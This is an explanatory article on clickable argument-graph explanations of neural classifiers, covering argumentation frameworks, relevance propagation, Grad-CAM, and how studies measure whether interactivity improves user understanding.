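# Clickable argument graphs for explaining a classifier, and whether user steering improves understanding

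## What it means to explain a prediction with arguments, and how understanding is measured

An argumentative explanation presents a classifier's prediction as a graph of reasons for and against it. A classifier is a model that assigns an input, such as an image or a text, to one of several classes. The nodes of the graph stand for pieces of the input, parts of the model or the prediction itself, and each arrow shows that one node strengthens or weakens another. In interactive versions, the user can click a node to see the details behind it. Argumentative explanation is part of explainable AI, which tries to make the outputs of AI models understandable to people. The graphs come from computational argumentation, a branch of symbolic AI that treats debates as mathematical objects.

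*Deep Argumentative Explanations* (Albini, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2020) presents a display for explaining a neural network's prediction, such as the label "Business" given to a news article with a probability of about 65 per cent. Between the article and the label, the screen shows a few word clouds, each standing for one hidden unit of the network. When the user clicks a cloud, it grows, and the words in the article that feed it are highlighted in green if they raise the unit's strength and in red if they lower it. Rago, in *A Little of That Human Touch*, describes a click of this sort on a unit that responds, roughly, to military terms. That unit counts against "Business", so the green words, which strengthen it, are evidence against the label.

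### The parts of a network

A neural network consists of simple arithmetic units called neurons, usually arranged in layers. Each connection between two neurons has a weight, a number set during training and fixed afterwards. For a given input, every neuron computes an activation by multiplying each incoming activation by the connection's weight, adding up the products and a constant, and passing the sum through a fixed function, often one that turns negative sums into zero. The neurons between the input and output are called hidden units.

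Suppose two hidden units feed the "Business" output. One has activation 2 and weight 1.5, so it contributes 3. The other has activation 3 and weight −0.5, so it contributes −1.5. Ignoring the constant, the output receives a total of 1.5. The weights are the same for every article, but the contributions vary because the activations do.

A convolutional network applies small sets of weights, called filters, at every position in the input. Each filter responds to one pattern wherever it occurs. In an image network, the filters slide over patches of pixels. The text classifier of Albini and colleagues has 20 filters that read two, three or four neighbouring words at a time, and a pooling step then keeps only each filter's strongest response. The filters learn their patterns during training and have no names, so the display represents each one with a word cloud of the phrases from training articles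 that activate it most.

Four methods for scoring parts of an input come up again and again in this work:

- LIME makes many altered copies of the input, records what the classifier does with them and fits a simple model to the results. It outputs a positive or negative weight for each feature, such as a word.
- SHAP also outputs a positive or negative score per feature, calculated from the feature's average effect on the prediction across combinations of the other features.
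- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output and passes its value backwards through the network by fixed rules. It outputs a relevance score for each input feature, and produces one for every neuron on the way.
- Grad-CAM outputs a coarse heatmap of the image regions that count towards a class. It uses gradients, which measure how sensitive the class score is to small changes, at the last convolutional layer.

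LIME and SHAP work on any classifier, while LRP and Grad-CAM need access to the network's insides.

### From debates to neurons

The graphs are based on a 1995 paper by the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung. In Dung's abstract argumentation framework, an argument is a point in a graph with no content of its own, and an arrow from *b* to *a* means that *b* attacks *a*. Formally, the framework is a pair ⟨*A*, *R*⁻⟩, where *A* is a set of arguments and *R*⁻ is the set of ordered pairs in which the first argument attacks the second. A rule called the semantics determines which arguments can be accepted together. *Argumentative XAI* (Čyras, Rago and colleagues, 2021) describes a basic requirement called freedom from conflict, which means that no argument in the chosen set may attack another member. Suppose *b* attacks *a*, *c* attacks *b*, and nothing attacks *c*. Then *c* is accepted, *b* is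 rejected, and *a* is accepted because *c* defends it against its only attacker.

A graph with only attacks cannot directly show a reason in favour of an argument. In the example, *c* helps *a* only by defeating *b*. Bipolar frameworks therefore add a support relation, *R*⁺, and Rago points to user studies in which people treated support as different from defence. Another extension, gradual semantics, replaces the in-or-out verdict with a function σ that gives each argument a numerical strength. Sensible versions obey rules such as "a stronger attacker leaves its target weaker". Quantitative bipolar frameworks also give each argument a starting strength, before its attackers and supporters are taken into account.

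By this point the framework looks a lot like a neural network, and Potyka (2020), in *Interpreting Neural Networks as Quantitative Argumentation Frameworks*, showed that the two are exactly equivalent for one class of feed-forward networks, which have no loops in their connections. This result doesn't explain much by itself, because redescribing several thousand neurons as several thousand arguments doesn't reduce the number of parts a reader has to follow. Potyka concedes that the networks remain hard to understand because of their size and density.

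Albini and colleagues treat neurons as arguments in Dung's abstract sense, in which anything may count as an argument if it attacks or supports something else. A neuron is not an argument in the everyday sense because it makes no claim. Dung's own examples include strategies in a game, and Čyras and colleagues list pixels, rules, filters and a model's outputs as candidates. A hidden unit qualifies because its contribution has a sign. In the arithmetic above, the unit that contributes 3 supports "Business" and the unit that contributes −1.5 attacks it.

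In an ordinary debate graph, a person draws the attacks and supports, and the semantics then determines the strengths. Rago describes the reverse order for a trained network. The researcher first takes the strengths from activations or similar quantities, then draws an attack or a support wherever those values fit the pattern expected of one.

Advocates of argument graphs also cite social scientists who hold that human reasoning, and most of what people say when they explain things, is argumentative. This is a decent reason to try the format, but it is weaker evidence that such a graph will help a person understand a classifier better, because the "arguments" in the graph are sums of products, while the claims about human explanation concern sentences.

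### Flat and deep explanations

LIME and SHAP produce flat explanations, which score input features by their contribution to the output but show no intermediate steps. LRP and Grad-CAM use hidden layers to compute their scores, but their explanations are usually flat too. A deep argumentative explanation (DAX) shows how inputs support or attack hidden units, and how these units in turn support or attack the prediction.

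Suppose the word "oil" appears in two articles and lowers the score for "Business" by the same amount in both, but through a filter for war reporting in one and a filter for chemistry in the other. A flat explanation marks "oil" in the same red both times, while a deep explanation also shows which filter was involved. The difference matters to someone who wants to know how the classifier will treat a third article. Albini and colleagues tested whether networks vary in this way and found that hidden activations can differ considerably even between near-identical inputs with near-identical outputs.

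A word cloud that stands for a filter is harder to interpret than a highlighted word, because the user has to guess what its phrases have in common. If the guess is wrong, any conclusion the user draws from that node is unreliable.

### Why let the user click

The most obvious reason to make an argument graph clickable is its size. Albini and colleagues generated a graph of 73 arguments from one short news article, and they describe clicking as a way for users to control how much information they receive. *Selective Explanations* (2023) draws on Tim Miller's review of social science, which found that people naturally explain things selectively because complete causal chains are often too large to take in. Miller also describes human explanations as contrastive (they address why one thing happened rather than another) and social.

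Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025), in *Interactivity x Explainability*, sort the known complaints about static image explanations into three groups: users face too much information at once, struggle to connect highlighted pixels with things they can name, and cannot probe further. Panigrahi and colleagues also admit that a designer could partly fix such problems by adjusting the static explanation case by case. If the problem is too much information, a shorter static graph is the obvious alternative to a clickable one.

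Shortening an explanation doesn't tailor it to what a particular person wants to know, though. One reader of the "Business" explanation may wonder why military vocabulary mattered, and another may want to know why the probability was only 65 per cent. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, argue that an interactive system can meet a wide range of expectations, including some beyond transparency, such as checking whether a prediction was fair to an individual. *ReasonX* (2026) takes up their idea that users should guide an explanation towards the questions they choose, and notes that few methods allow this.

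Panigrahi and colleagues warn that users who can steer an explanation might keep interacting until it agrees with what they already believed. *On Selective, Mutable and Dialogic XAI*, a review of 48 existing studies, describes the evidence on benefits as unclear.

"Interactive" also covers two different activities. A revealing interaction, such as clicking a word cloud, shows more or less of an explanation that stays the same. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations…* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) gave participants a slider that set how many words were highlighted, which is also a revealing interaction. An altering interaction changes the input or what the model attends to, so the prediction or the explanation may change. That study's interface also let participants delete a word from a text and see the effect on the prediction. CHM-Corr++, the image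 interface in *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look…* (2024), lets users choose the regions that the model compares with its training examples.

Altering an input does not change the classifier's weights, so other writers divide the subject differently. Chromik and Butz, in *Human-XAI Interaction*, separate "dialogue", in which the model's behaviour stays the same, from "control", in which the user adjusts the model, and they count input editing as dialogue. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) likewise separates inspecting an explanation from correcting it. The distinction between revealing and altering is more useful for studying what people learn, because users who reveal more of an explanation can learn only what it already contained, while users who alter an input can test how the classifier responds to the change.

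### What studies measure

Measuring understanding requires human participants, unlike measuring faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. Studies use "understanding" to refer to at least five things they measure.

Panigrahi and colleagues tested whether people could read an explanation correctly by asking them which parts of a bird it marked as most and least important. A person can pass this test and still be unable to predict what the classifier will do next.

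**Predicting the model's output.** The participant sees an input, usually with an explanation, and predicts what the model will decide. In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) say that someone understands an algorithm if they can see which attributes cause its action and predict how changes in the situation would change its output. They called this objective understanding and tested it with quiz questions.

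**Decision accuracy** is the share of cases in which a person judges correctly, for example by accepting right predictions and rejecting wrong ones. It differs from how well a person can predict the model's output, as Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*. They showed people 24 plates of food, with explanations from a simulated AI that was right three times out of four. One group was told each plate's true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. Another group saw the AI's recommendation and judged the fat content themselves. People must study the explanation to predict the AI's decision, but they can judge the fat content without it, and many presumably do because thinking takes effort.

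**Over-reliance** is accepting the model's output when it is wrong. A study can measure it only if the model makes enough mistakes, so experimenters often show as many wrong predictions as right ones.

Some studies measure **self-reported understanding or trust** by asking participants to rate statements such as "I trust this AI to assess the fat content of food" (Buçinca and colleagues). In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) developed a six-item questionnaire for how predictable a system feels. They found that explanations changed how predictable the system felt but did not make people's predictions more accurate.

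An invented example shows how widely results on these measures can differ. Two groups of editors check the topic labels on 40 articles, where 20 labels are right and 20 are wrong. One group sees a plain list of important words, and the other sees a clickable graph.

| | Word list | Clickable graph |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| Right labels accepted | 17 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
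| Wrong labels rejected | 12 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Over-reliance | 40% | 80% |
| Decision accuracy | 72.5% | 57.5% |

The editors with the graph click on a filter, find sensible-looking words behind it, and trust the classifier more. But they accept 16 of the 20 mistakes, because such words can also lie behind a wrong label. With the plates of food, people also put more trust in the type of explanation with which they caught fewer of the AI's errors.

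Decision accuracy also depends on the mix of right and wrong labels. Suppose 36 of the 40 labels had been right, and each group had accepted right labels and rejected wrong ones at the same rates as before. Decision accuracy would then be 82.5 per cent with the word list and 87.5 per cent with the graph. The graph would look like an improvement even though over-reliance would still be 80 per cent.

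### The same content without the clicks

Even if the clickable graph clearly outperformed the word list in that experiment, the result wouldn't show why. The graph contains hidden units and the word list doesn't, so either the extra content or the clicking could explain the result. To isolate the effect of clicking, a study has to compare the clickable graph with a static explanation that contains the same information.

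Earlier research on teaching graphics had the same problem. Tversky, Morrison and Betrancourt (2002), in *Animation*, reviewed experiments in which animated diagrams seemed to beat static ones, and found that the two had rarely been equivalent. In a lesson on circulation, only the animated diagram of the heart included the blood pathways. Other experiments let only the animation group interact with the material.

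Explanation studies have the same weakness. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment on a university admissions algorithm, the interactive version let people change an applicant's attributes freely and watch the decision update, while the static version offered a fixed set of 20 applicants to browse. Any difference in results between the two may reflect which examples people saw. Panigrahi and colleagues acknowledge that their versions were not directly comparable either, because the static heatmap had a colour gradient and the one with a slider did not.

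A fair control is easy to build for a revealing interaction. If a graph has six clickable filters, the static version prints all six expanded views on one page. Altering interactions are harder to control for because the possible screens multiply. The bird images had six editable parts with two options each, which makes 64 possible pictures. An experimenter can instead record the screens that one participant's edits produce and replay them to a second participant, who then sees the same content without having chosen it.

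However, a static page showing all six views is crowded. If users who click through the views do better than users who see that page, the benefit may come from seeing less at a time, which a shorter static page might provide just as well. To attribute the benefit to users' own choices, a study also needs the shorter static page as a control.

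## Turning a trained network into supporters and attackers

Albini and colleagues build a deep argumentative explanation in three steps. Step 1 picks the parts of the network to show and links them. Step 2 turns the links into supports and attacks and gives every argument a strength. Step 3 draws the result for a user. *Argflow* (2021), a software toolkit for making these explanations, follows the same steps. Everything a click can reveal has been computed by the end of step 2. The calculations involve no randomness, so the same network and prediction always give the same graph.

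### Choosing the parts to show

In step 1, the researcher chooses some neurons, or groups of neurons, as nodes and sorts them into levels, which Albini and colleagues call strata. The top stratum contains only the output neuron for the predicted class. Every node below it must have a path of connections to at least one node in the next stratum up. An explanation needs at least three strata, because one with only inputs and an output would be flat.

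The method then records an influence wherever a path runs from one node to another. At this point an influence means only that the first node could affect the second. The input determines whether it does, and in which direction. The strata don't have to be neighbouring layers, so an influence can run through layers that the explanation leaves out.

Albini and colleagues made three versions, each with three strata:

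| Version | Input nodes | Hidden nodes | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 150 words | 20 filters, after pooling | Topic of a news article |
| Image classifier (VGG16) | 50,176 pixels | 512 filters in the last convolutional layer | One of 1,000 kinds of object |
| Recidivism network | 58 inputs, each 0 or 1 | 8 hidden units | Whether a defendant reoffends within two years |

Many of these nodes are groups of neurons. In the text classifier, each word's node covers the 300 numbers that represent the word. Each VGG16 filter covers a 14 by 14 grid of neurons. The recidivism network is small enough to show whole. It uses the COMPAS records of criminal defendants and takes in twelve facts about each person, such as age and number of earlier offences. Each fact has one input for every possible value, and only the input that matches the person is 1.

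### A network with three inputs

Step 2 needs one rule for relations and another for strengths. The simplest relation rule uses the sign of *w* × *a*, where *a* is a neuron's activation and *w* is the weight of its connection to a neuron it feeds. The first neuron supports the second if the product is positive, attacks it if the product is negative, and has no relation to it if the product is zero. The graph omits any node with no remaining route to the output.

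For example, suppose a network has three inputs, two hidden units and one output. Each input is 1. The neurons have no biases (added constants), and the hidden units turn negative sums into zero. Hidden unit A has weights 2, −0.5 and 0.5, so its value is 2. Hidden unit B has weights 0.5, 1 and −0.5, so its value is 1. The output weights are 1.5 for A and −1 for B, so the output is 3 − 1 = 2. A therefore supports the output with strength 3, and B attacks it with strength 1.

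The inputs' contributions to A and B need rescaling to be comparable with these numbers. Input 1 contributes 2 to A, and the output multiplies A by 1.5, so input 1 has a strength of 3. B's output weight has a size of 1, so the contributions to B stay the same size.

| Argument | Target | Contribution to target | Relation | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Output | 3 | Support | 3 |
| B | Output | −1 | Attack | 1 |
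| Input 1 | A | 2 | Support | 3 |
| Input 2 | A | −0.5 | Attack | 0.75 |
| Input 3 | A | 0.5 | Support | 0.75 |
| Input 1 | B | 0.5 | Support | 0.5 |
| Input 2 | B | 1 | Support | 1 |
| Input 3 | B | −0.5 | Attack | 0.5 |

The strength of each target is the sum of its supporters' contributions minus the sum of its attackers'. For the output this is 3 − 1 = 2. For A it is 3 − 0.75 + 0.75 = 3, and for B it is 0.5 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.

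Each input appears twice in the table because it affects the output through two hidden units. Input 1 supports both, which strengthens the output through A and weakens it through B. A single argument for input 1 would need two strengths, 3 towards A and 0.5 towards B. Albini and colleagues therefore require the graph to be a tree, with the output at the root and every other argument pointing to exactly one target. An input then gets a separate argument for each hidden unit it influences.

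A flat explanation would add the two routes and score the inputs 2.5, −1.75 and 1.25. These scores also sum to 2, but they don't show that input 3 helps partly by weakening B, a unit that counts against the output.

The duplication makes some graphs very large. VGG16's graph for one photograph has 1,472,224 arguments, or about 29 per pixel. An example from the recidivism network has 92, which seven active hidden units with twelve inputs each would produce (84 inputs, 7 hidden units and the output). The news article's graph has only 73 because pooling keeps one response per filter, and that response depends on at most four words.

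More strata would make the tree grow much faster. If a word reached the output through two hidden layers of 20 units each, it could need a separate argument for each of 400 routes. *Neural QBAFs* (Sukpanichnant, Rago and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up by three of the four DAX authors and a new colleague, instead uses one argument per connection and groups the arguments that stand for the same neuron. The word would then need only 20 arguments.

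### Relevance in the text classifier

The sign rule works when a single weight joins two neurons. Between a word and a pooled filter there are hundreds of weights and a pooling step, so for text Albini and colleagues use layer-wise relevance propagation, the method that Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced for images. LRP divides each neuron's relevance among the neurons below in proportion to what they contributed. Under its basic rule, LRP-0, neuron *i* receives this much relevance from neuron *j*:

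*R*ᵢ←ⱼ = (*a*ᵢ × *w*ᵢⱼ ÷ Σₖ *a*ₖ × *w*ₖⱼ) × *R*ⱼ

The part in brackets is *i*'s share of the total input to *j*. In the example, A's share of the output is 3/2 and B's is −1/2. Multiplying both by the output's relevance of 2 gives 3 and −1, the same numbers as before. The shares always sum to 1, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, a property called conservation.

Arras, Horn and colleagues (2017), in *What is relevant in a text document?*, had already applied LRP to a text network of much the same design, adding a small term to avoid dividing by numbers near zero. They divide the class score among the filters, then assign all of each filter's relevance to the stretch of text whose response pooling kept. They divide that relevance among the numbers that represent the words, then add up the relevance of each word's numbers. This sum can hide a conflict, since some of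 a word's numbers may count for the filter and others against it.

The DAX version uses LRP twice. Let *R*(*o*, *j*) be the relevance that filter *j* receives when LRP starts from the output, and *R*(*j*, *i*) the relevance that word *i* receives when LRP starts from filter *j*. The filter supports the output if *R*(*o*, *j*) is positive and attacks it if *R*(*o*, *j*) is negative. The sign of *R*(*j*, *i*) decides in the same way between support and attack from the word to the filter. The strengths are:

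- for the output, its activation *a*ₒ
- for filter *j*, |*R*(*o*, *j*)|
- for word *i* as an argument about filter *j*, |*R*(*j*, *i*) × *R*(*o*, *j*) ÷ *a*ⱼ|

The vertical bars remove any minus sign, because the relation already records the direction. *R*(*o*, *j*) ÷ *a*ⱼ is the rescaling factor from the example, where it was 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5 for A.

These strengths explain the class's score, not its probability. A final operation, the softmax, turns all the class scores into probabilities that sum to 1. With four topics, a score of 2 for "Business" means a probability of 71 per cent if the other three topics score 0, but 25 per cent if they also score 2. Arras and colleagues start from the score before the softmax, and the DAX strengths can add up only if they start there too. A filter that added 1 to every topic's score would therefore count as a supporter of "Business", even though removing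 it would leave all four probabilities unchanged.

### Two requirements on the strengths

The relations in a DAX have to fit the strengths. Albini and colleagues define this fit in advance by listing properties that the strengths must have, and they chose two for the text classifier.

Dialectical monotonicity requires that strengthening an argument strengthens whatever it supports and weakens whatever it attacks. Suppose σ gives the strengths before a change and σ′ the strengths after it, and that among the attackers and supporters of α only β has changed. Then:

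- if (β, α) ∈ *R*⁺ and σ′(β) > σ(β), then σ′(α) > σ(α)
- if (β, α) ∈ *R*⁻ and σ′(β) > σ(β), then σ′(α) < σ(α)

Additive monotonicity is stricter. It requires an argument's strength to equal the total strength of its supporters minus the total strength of its attackers:

σ(α) = Σ σ(β) over all β that support α − Σ σ(β) over all β that attack α

Applied literally, this formula would give every word a strength of zero, because nothing supports or attacks a word. Sukpanichnant and colleagues avoid this by adding an imaginary argument beneath each input argument. Another option is to apply the formula only from the hidden units upwards.

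The additive property implies the dialectical one, because adding 1 to a supporter adds exactly 1 to its target when everything else stays fixed. Doubling input 2 in the example illustrates both properties. Its attack on A grows from 0.75 to 1.5, which lowers A's strength from 3 to 2.25. Its support for B grows from 1 to 2, which raises B's strength from 1 to 2. The output then drops from 2 to 0.25.

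The text classifier satisfies the additive property because LRP conserves relevance. When LRP starts from filter *j*, the words' relevances sum to *a*ⱼ. Multiplying each relevance by |*R*(*o*, *j*)| ÷ *a*ⱼ makes them sum to |*R*(*o*, *j*)|, the filter's strength. The filters' signed relevances also sum to the class score.

This argument assumes no biases, but real networks usually have them. Samek, Arras and colleagues note in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* that conservation is then only approximate, because some of the relevance goes to the biases. Arras and colleagues, like Sukpanichnant and colleagues, divide each bias equally among the incoming neurons. This restores the sums but can change the labels. If A has a bias of 3, each of its three inputs gets 1 added to its contribution, so the contributions go from 2, −0.5 and 0.5 to 3, 0.5 and 1.5.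 Input 2 now counts as a supporter of A, although raising input 2 still lowers A.

The choice of LRP rule matters even more. Samek and colleagues recommend LRP-0 only for simple functions, such as the top of an image network, because its scores become noisy in deep networks. This noise is a minor concern for a text classifier with one convolutional layer. For the lower convolutional layers of an image network, they use a rule that counts only positive contributions. Applied to A, this rule would divide the strength of 3 into 2.4 for input 1 and 0.6 for input 3, and would remove the attack from input 2.

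Something similar could happen in newer architectures. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) extended LRP to transformers and many other designs by writing rules for 47 basic operations, which covered 99.92 per cent of the operations in 15 varied architectures. Where a network adds two numbers, the suggested rule divides relevance between them in proportion to their absolute values. If the numbers are 3 and −1, their sum of 2 splits into 1.5 and 0.5, both positive. An argument graph built on that rule would show two supporters where LRP-0 would give a supporter and an attacker.

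### Support without attack in images

For VGG16, Albini and colleagues take the strengths from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to compute an importance weight *g*ⱼ for each filter *j* and multiplies the filter's grid of activations by that weight. They then enlarge the resulting map to the size of the image to get *G*ⱼ.

Filter *j* supports the predicted class if *g*ⱼ > 0, and the pixel at position (*x*, *y*) supports filter *j* if *G*ⱼ(*x*, *y*) > 0. The pixel's strength is *G*ⱼ(*x*, *y*). A filter's strength is the sum of its pixels' strengths, and the output's strength is the sum of its filters' strengths. The 50,176 pixel values for each filter come from a grid of 196 numbers, so neighbouring pixels can't be very independent arguments.

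Albini and colleagues leave the attack relation out of this version because Grad-CAM concentrates on features that count in favour of a class. Suppose a filter for strings contributes 5 to "guitar" and a filter for piano keys contributes −2. The graph would include only the strings and give "guitar" a strength of 5, so a user could not tell whether anything counted against the label.

The image version satisfies both monotonicity properties, as Albini and colleagues state, but this means less than it does for text. The LRP strengths used for text add up to a score that the network computes, apart from the biases, whereas with Grad-CAM the output's strength is defined as the total of the filters' strengths. That total is generally not VGG16's score for the class, because it omits the negative filters and because three more layers process the filters' activations before the network produces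 the score.

### Critical support in the recidivism network

The recidivism version goes back to the sign of weight times activation and adds a third relation. A neuron *x* gives critical support to a neuron *y* if *y* is active and would switch off without *x*'s contribution:

*a*ᵧ > 0 and *a*ᵧ − *w*ₓᵧ × *a*ₓ ≤ 0

Here *w*ₓᵧ is the weight from *x* to *y*. In the three-input example, input 1 critically supports A because it accounts for all of A's net value of 2. Input 3 gives A only ordinary support, since A would still have a value of 1.5 without it. Input 2 critically supports B. Critical support identifies the contributions that a unit depends on for its entire net value, which the size of a strength alone doesn't show.

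The strengths are |*w*ⱼₒ × *a*ⱼ| for a hidden unit and |*w*ᵢⱼ × *w*ⱼₒ × *a*ᵢ| for an input. Albini and colleagues replace the two monotonicity properties with binary counterfactuality, which requires that subtracting a critical supporter's strength from its target's strength give zero or less. In symbols, if α critically supports β, then σ(β) > 0 and σ(β) − σ(α) ≤ 0.

The network's activation function complicates this. Its hidden units apply tanh, which squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1, and then turn negative values into zero. If A also did this, its inputs would still sum to 2, but its activation would be only 0.964 and its strength 1.5 × 0.964, or about 1.45. The net strength of its inputs would still be 3, so additive monotonicity fails. Tanh doesn't cause the same problem for dialectical monotonicity, because it always rises when its input rises. Albini and colleagues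 use tanh in a toy network that has this second property.

As written, the test for critical support also accepts inputs that aren't critical. An input that contributes 1 to a sum of 2 passes because 0.96 − 1 is below zero, but without that input the sum would be 1 and the unit would still be active, at 0.76. Binary counterfactuality still holds in this case, because the strengths are the two sides of the test multiplied by the same output weight.

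Even when the arithmetic is right, switching off the input for a defendant's age group without switching on another describes a person with no age. Critical support therefore concerns only the unit's sum, and doesn't show what the network would predict for a real defendant who differed in one respect.

### Whether influence is enough for support

An obvious objection to all three versions is that "support" means only positive numerical influence. For the text classifier, we can describe that influence quite precisely. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) shows that in networks built from straight-line pieces, such as those whose units turn negative sums into zero, LRP that includes the biases gives the same scores as multiplying each input by its gradient. Near its current inputs, the example network computes 2.5*x*₁ − 1.75*x*₂ + 1.25*x*₃, and these coefficients are the flat scores from earlier.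 The formula fails further away. With inputs 1 and 3 at zero, it gives −1.75 but the network gives −1, because A can't fall below zero.

By a reason for thinking that a picture shows a horse, people usually mean something that makes a horse more likely and that another person could dispute. A slope multiplied by a value is not a reason in this sense. Samek and colleagues mention a competition-winning image model that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the picture. In a DAX of that model, a filter that responded to the tag would be a strong supporter of "horse". The graph would describe the model correctly, even though nobody arguing about whether the picture shows a horse would offer the tag as a reason.

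Albini and colleagues reply that they call a relation "support" because it represents agreement between two nodes and so carries positive influence. More importantly, they require properties of the kind found in human debates, such as attacks weakening their targets, and they say this requirement distinguishes DAX from work that only visualises networks. Sukpanichnant and colleagues prove that their own LRP-based graphs satisfy twelve such properties, and conclude that the graphs may align with human reasoning. Potyka offers some further support, having found that the arithmetic of certain neural networks gives stronger guarantees than existing methods designed for argument graphs.

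The properties rule out some ways of assigning strengths. If the strengths in the example were the sizes of the output weights, A would have 1.5 and B would have 1, and the difference of 0.5 would be unrelated to the output of 2. But the properties are too weak to show that something is a debate. A household budget has both monotonicity properties if income counts as support and spending as attack. One of the twelve properties concerns arguments with different starting strengths, and it holds only because every argument in the graphs of Sukpanichnant and colleagues starts at zero.

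The properties don't determine which arrows are supports. In a DAX, input 2 supports B because it raises B's value. Sukpanichnant and colleagues instead take the sign from the relevance that LRP passes down from the output. B has a relevance of −1 and passes −1 to input 2, so in their graph input 2 *attacks* B. The three inputs' strengths in that graph, −0.5, −1 and 0.5, still add up to −1. Both schemes pass their own version of the additive test, but they label the same connection in opposite ways. A user therefore needs to know whether "support" means raising the hidden unit's value or helping the prediction, which no list of properties can establish.

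Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, show what a closer link to reasons might involve. They record a neuron's activations on many inputs and treat the list of activations as a reason. They then use the list to calculate how far a rational person should shift their belief in a proposition, such as "the image shows a 3". The reason's strength is half the natural logarithm of the factor by which the odds change, so a strength of 2.36 multiplies the odds by about 112.

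They tested this on a network that reads handwritten digits. For each image, they took the 20 neurons in one hidden layer that counted most strongly against the correct digit and pushed their activations in the opposite direction. This changed the network's answer every time for every digit except 1. Steering the network to a particular digit was harder and worked about 60 per cent of the time for most digits.

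Their measure can disagree with DAX about the same neuron. A neuron that is active only when the image shows a 3 is a strong reason by their measure, even if the next layer gives it a weight of zero. A DAX would leave it out, which is right for someone who wants to know what produced this prediction. "Reason" can also mean a cause, as when rust is the reason a door sticks, and a DAX supporter is a reason in that sense. Calling it a reason is misleading only if a user takes a strong supporter as evidence that the prediction is correct.

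## What the screen shows and what a click reveals

Albini and colleagues don't intend users to see the tree of arguments that step 2 produces. The tree shows hidden units as numbered bubbles, and the numbers mean nothing to a reader. In step 3, the designer decides which arguments to show, how to lay them out and how to picture each hidden unit. The first two decisions make up the format, φ. The third is a mapping, χ, from hidden units to something people can read, such as word clouds.

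These decisions don't alter the relations or the strengths, but screens built from the same tree can leave very different impressions. Albini and colleagues expect the right amount of detail to depend on the audience, and suggest that expert developers may benefit from seeing more arguments than lay users. They also vary the format, using a conversation between the user and the system for a toy network small enough to show whole, and a clickable diagram for the three real networks.

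### A news article before and after the click

The tree for the "Business" article has 73 arguments. The diagram has three levels: the article's words, the word clouds that stand for filters, and the predicted class with its probability of 64.97 per cent. It shows only the top three supporters and attackers among the filters. A larger cloud means a stronger argument, and the arrow from a cloud to the class is green for support and red for attack.

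Albini and colleagues build the clouds from 1,000 randomly chosen training articles, so the article on the screen affects a cloud's size but not its phrases. The cloud shows what usually activates the filter, and the user has to click to see what activated it in this article.

Before any click, the highlighting covers the whole article and combines each word's effects through several filters. When the user clicks the rightmost cloud, it grows and the highlighting shows only how the words affect that cloud's filter. The new highlighting can cover no more than four neighbouring words, because a filter's response depends on at most that many. The user can then compare this short phrase with the cloud. If they look nothing alike, the cloud is probably a poor label for what the filter did in this article.

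This is very little hidden content: even six clouds would conceal at most 24 highlighted words.

### What the click adds to a net score

In the three-input network from the previous section, for example, the output of 2 comes from hidden unit A, which supports the output with strength 3, and hidden unit B, which attacks it with strength 1. Suppose that before any click, the screen shows each input's net effect on the output, and that clicking A or B replaces these scores with each input's relation to that unit.

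| Input | Before a click | After clicking A | After clicking B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | Supports A, 3 | Supports B, 0.5 |
| 2 | −1.75 | Attacks A, 0.75 | Supports B, 1 |
| 3 | 1.25 | Supports A, 0.75 | Attacks B, 0.5 |

Before the user clicks B, input 3 looks helpful. After the click, it turns red because it weakens B. B counts against the output, so weakening it helps the prediction. Input 3's net score of 1.25 doesn't show that 0.5 of it, or 40 per cent, comes from weakening B.

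The difference matters for predicting other cases. If inputs 1 and 2 are both zero, B is already inactive and input 3 has no attacker to weaken. The output is then 0.75, but someone who knew only the net score would have expected 1.25.

Clicking B also turns input 2 green, even though input 2 counts against the prediction through both hidden units. To read the clicked view correctly, the user has to combine the colour of the input with the colour of the arrow above it. A red input under a red arrow, for example, supports the prediction.

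The unclicked news display may not show net scores. Albini and colleagues set a word's highlighting by "the sum of the (dialectical) strengths of all arguments representing that word", and strengths are never negative. Taken literally, this rule would give the three inputs 3.5, 1.75 and 1.25. Input 1 would look stronger than it is, because the rule adds the strengths of its two routes even though they have opposite effects. To make the unclicked view match a flat explanation, a designer would have to restore the signs before adding.

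### A guitar and a defendant

VGG16 labels one photograph an electric guitar with a probability of 80.23 per cent, and the tree for this prediction has 1,472,224 arguments. The display shows only the eight strongest of the 512 filters in the last convolutional layer. Albini and colleagues picture each filter by activation maximisation, which repeatedly adjusts an image's pixels to make the filter respond more strongly, with penalties to limit noise. The process didn't settle for some filters the first time, so the researchers inspected the images by eye and reran it for those filters, in one round for 3,000 steps.

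At first, a heatmap over the photograph shows each pixel's total strength across filters. Clicking a filter's picture changes the heatmap to show that filter alone. In the guitar example, the clicked filter's picture reminded Albini and colleagues of guitar strings. The picture has no caption, so users have to guess what it shows, and they can use the heatmap to check their guess. This check is rough because the filter's grid has only 14 values along each side of an image 224 pixels wide, or one for every 16 pixels. The heatmap can therefore show where the strings are as a group but can't single out one string.

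Hidden units are easier to draw in the network that predicts reoffending. Every input is 0 or 1, so a unit's weights show exactly how much each input would add to its sum, and the designer can draw the unit without examples or optimisation. Albini and colleagues draw each hidden unit as a pie chart, with one slice for each input, such as an age group, sized by the strength of its effect. Red marks inputs that lower the unit's activation, while green and blue mark inputs that raise it. Darker slices show which inputs apply to the defendant, with dark blue for critical support.

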